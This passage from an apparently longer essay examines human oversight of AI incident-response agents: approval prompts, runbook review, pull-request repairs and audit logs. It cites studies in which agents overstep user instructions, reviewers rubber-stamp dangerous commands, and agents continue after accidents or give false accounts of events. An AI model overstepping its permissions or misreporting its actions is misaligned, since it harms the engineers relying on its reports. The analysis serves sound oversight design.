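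Good evidence may matter more to a reviewer than the text of the command. In Microsoft's example, Azure's agent is running in Review mode, where it waits for approval before each change. At 3:47 a.m. it proposes restarting a service called `prod-api`. It lists the memory use (94%, climbing since 1:30), the lack of recent releases, and a past incident that a restart resolved. An engineer can confirm the first two in a minute by opening the memory graph and the release log. The proposal doesn't include how many customer requests will fail during the restart.

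A team at AWS goes further by having its agent write a complete brief. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling halfway. Within 14 minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis, its reasons for ruling out the alternatives and a recommended next step. The engineer read this and replied in one sentence. She could review it quickly because the agent had chosen what to include, but she had to trust that it left out nothing important. The brief would have sounded just as confident from an agent that never checked what else reads `shop-settings`.

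### Reviewing a procedure once

An engineer who reviews the `restore-configmap` runbook when it enters the library can spend an afternoon reading every step, running it against a test cluster and asking the payments team whether they use the same settings. Everyone who runs it later benefits from that work. Someone reviewing a new `kubectl patch` during an outage has only a minute or two, and another reviewer has to start again when a nearly identical patch comes up next month.

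Reviewing a runbook before an incident is worthwhile only if the team later uses it. Suppose the review takes three hours. In the hypothetical company with 1,000 incidents a year, the team uses its tenth most-used runbook about 13 times a year, so the review takes about 14 minutes per use in the first year. The team uses its 200th most-used runbook once in 18 months, so it spends three hours on review for a single use. For rare repairs, reviewing the command during the incident may take less time.

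Calm reviews also have to compete with live incidents, which came first in the AWS team that D'Antonio and Xie followed.

A more serious objection to approval in advance is that nobody can review the state the system will be in during a future incident. AWS gives the example of an agent that sees a pod restarting on its memory limit, doubles the memory and applies the change. This is a good repair when the system is quiet, but it may not be during a release. Like the playbook in the S3 outage, `restore-configmap` could pass every test and become dangerous later, if a colleague made `payments` depend on the cache size too.

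A calm review can establish what a procedure does, but somebody still has to decide whether to run it during a given incident. Engineers can write part of that decision into the runbook as checks, and the on-call engineer has to make the rest. The review saves her from working out what the steps do, but the word "approved" may tempt her to run them without asking whether she should.

An experiment with rules made in advance gives some reason to worry about this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's work with email, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something.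 Those with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the agent worked, and they approved most of the overreach themselves.

None of the participants had a software background, and a rule about "deleting something" is much vaguer than a tested runbook. But a team that approves a runbook beforehand and still requires approval at every use is using an "ask" rule. The later approvals protect the service only if the engineer makes a fresh decision each time.

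### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its users for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the task plans that Claude Code asks them to approve.

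Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad command by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic offers in place of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

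Testers working in somebody else's environment have little to lose, and an engineer responsible for a payments system would presumably check commands more carefully. She also sees a few requests a night, not fifty in a row. But the dangerous commands in this test were obvious, while the `checkout` repair looks reasonable. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

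Developers describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these prompts. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is encouraging for incident work because nearly every request from an incident agent is of that kind.

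The contents of a request measurably affect human review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers requests from an agent doing office tasks. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. For example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built earlier from the raw invoices. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

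| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

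The volunteers who saw the effect in one statement did best, although the gap between them and the volunteers with the log could be due to chance. The invoice case resembles the shared ConfigMap because both requests look fine until the reviewer learns about a connection that the request leaves out. A line such as "also read by `payments`" supplies that connection. The quality of the effect statement depends on the software that produces it, and Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2% of the violations in their tests.

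More information also made people refuse more good requests, which delays repairs during an outage. Suppose an incident agent asks for approval 100 times, and two of the requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, reviewers with a short description would stop 0.9 of the two on average and refuse about eight good repairs. Reviewers with the effect statement would stop 1.5 and refuse about 14. The effect statement would therefore prevent 0.6 more accidents on average and delay about six more repairs, which is worth it if the accident is a lost database and probably not if it is an unnecessary restart. Real reviewers might refuse fewer good repairs, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which may have made the volunteers suspicious.

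Neither experiment involved on-call engineers in an outage, so the exact rates don't apply to that setting. It would still be rash to rely on human approval as the main protection against a harmful repair. However, in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of what developers want AI systems to do, those who answered about infrastructure and operations wanted help investigating incidents but insisted on human approval for any change to production.

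### More work than anyone can read

Reading what an agent did afterwards is another form of review, and it runs into a problem of numbers. sanchitmehta reports that Microsoft's engineers could read fifty of the Azure agent's investigations a week when the agent was handling about ten thousand. That is one in 200. If they had picked the fifty at random, a fault that spoiled 20 investigations a week would have turned up in their sample only about one week in ten:

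$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{10{,}000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.095$$

Reading low-scoring investigations worked better than reading randomly chosen ones, but it finds only the faults that lower the score. An investigation with a convincing but wrong conclusion might score well.

The team then had the agent find and fix the errors that stalled its own investigations. The engineers review each fix by hand before merging it. A fix for an error that stalls hundreds of investigations takes one review, so the engineers can resolve many more stalls in the same time. But they no longer see the errors that the agent fails to look for.

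Google expects the same problem in code review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues predict that AI will multiply the volume of new code by four to ten, and that reviewing it all line by line will tire reviewers, who will then approve code without reading it. They want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies instead. They also want one agent to write the code and another to write its tests, so that the same mistake doesn't end up in both.

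Their argument concerns software development, and they give no measurements of rubber-stamping, but it applies fairly directly to repairs. The number of commands to review grows with the number of incidents, while the number of runbooks grows only when the team adds one. A company whose agent handles ten thousand incidents a week can have people read 200 runbooks properly. If each incident ended in one request and each request took 33 seconds to review, the median for Hossain and colleagues' effect statement, the reviews would take about 92 hours a week. Reviewers working at that pace would probably soon behave like Anthropic's testers.

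### Repair by pull request

An agent can also leave the live system alone and propose a change to the files from which the company builds it. AWS describes such an arrangement in *Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI*, using the old name of Ops Agent:

1. An alarm fires. The incident agent investigates and writes a mitigation plan.
2. A small program sends the plan to a queue, which starts a temporary build machine.
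3. The machine installs Kiro, AWS's coding agent, and gives it the plan as its instructions.
4. Kiro edits the files on a separate branch. Its instructions allow it to change at most three files and to create or delete none, and tell it to change nothing if the plan is ambiguous.
5. Ordinary software checks the number of files, the syntax, and whether Kiro touched any protected file.
6. The software opens a pull request that includes the incident agent's reasoning.
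7. A developer reviews the pull request and merges it, and the usual release process applies it.

In this design, Kiro uses its shell on a build machine, and nothing reaches production until a person has read the diff. The reviewer sees every changed line, and the team can reverse the merge later. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) recommends this route for Kubernetes changes in general. In one of its sample policies, the cluster rejects an agent's attempt to delete a running service and returns an error message with instructions to open a pull request instead.

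A pull request takes longer than a direct command because it adds steps. AWS says the whole cycle takes minutes rather than hours, but it gives no measurements, and comparing the cycle with an hour of manual work makes it look fast. In the shop, the agent might find the cause at 03:08 and open a pull request at 03:13. If the tests take five minutes, the review three and the release ten, payments would recover at 03:31, compared with 03:17 when the engineer approved a change to the live system. Changes to a program may take much longer to release. Google spent over an hour rebuilding software during its cluster outage. Pull requests therefore suit the lasting fix better than the first mitigation, unless the outage is mild.

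In the `checkout` outage, the repository already holds the right cache size, 256 MiB, because the edit at 02:48 bypassed it. An agent asked to restore that size would open an empty pull request.

Even if a pull request contains the better repair, a separate ConfigMap for `checkout`, its diff can mislead the reviewer. Suppose the release process applies every file in the repository. The file for `shop-settings` still has 256 MiB, so merging the change would overwrite the live 2 GiB and slow `payments` down after all. The reviewer couldn't see this from the diff, which leaves out unchanged files. To prevent it, the agent would have to compare the files with the live system and also raise the value in the `shop-settings` file to 2 GiB.

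### What the record shows afterwards

When something goes wrong later, engineers search the records of what the agent did. A runbook leaves one entry with its name, parameters, time, approver and result. A team can easily count how often `restore-configmap` ran last quarter and how often it had to put the saved copy back. With free commands, the team would first have to decide which differently written patches were the same repair.

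A reviewer has more to read when an agent writes its own commands. Agents investigate at length before they repair anything, so the two commands that changed the shop's system would come at the end of a long list of harmless ones. AWS describes the same problem with its full recordings of engineers' shell sessions on rented servers. With hundreds of machines and thousands of entries, a reviewer has to work out which commands are routine and which are the first sign of an attack, and AWS suggests using a language model for this.

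A builder can use detailed logs to give a free command much the same labels as a runbook. Azure's agent logs every `az` command as a separate event. For each mitigation, its audit trail also records the agent's identity, the exact operation, the diagnosis that led to it and whether it worked.

Both kinds of record can leave out what ran. An entry for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what ran if nobody kept the file, and an entry for `restore-configmap` can mislead if someone has rewritten the runbook since, so the log should store the script or the runbook's version. The platform, not the agent, should write the record. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened after 68% of the accidents, and gave a false account of events after another 11%. Narasimha recommends linking each request, tool call, approval and resulting change in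 a single trace, and having Kubernetes log both the agent and the person it was acting for.

On the morning after the missed deadline, the payments team would search these records for the cause of its service's slowdown. A search for `payments` would find nothing, because the runbook entry and the `kubectl` commands mention only `checkout` and `shop-settings`. The team would have to think to search for the ConfigMap, unless the shop had stored the list of services that read it with the approval.
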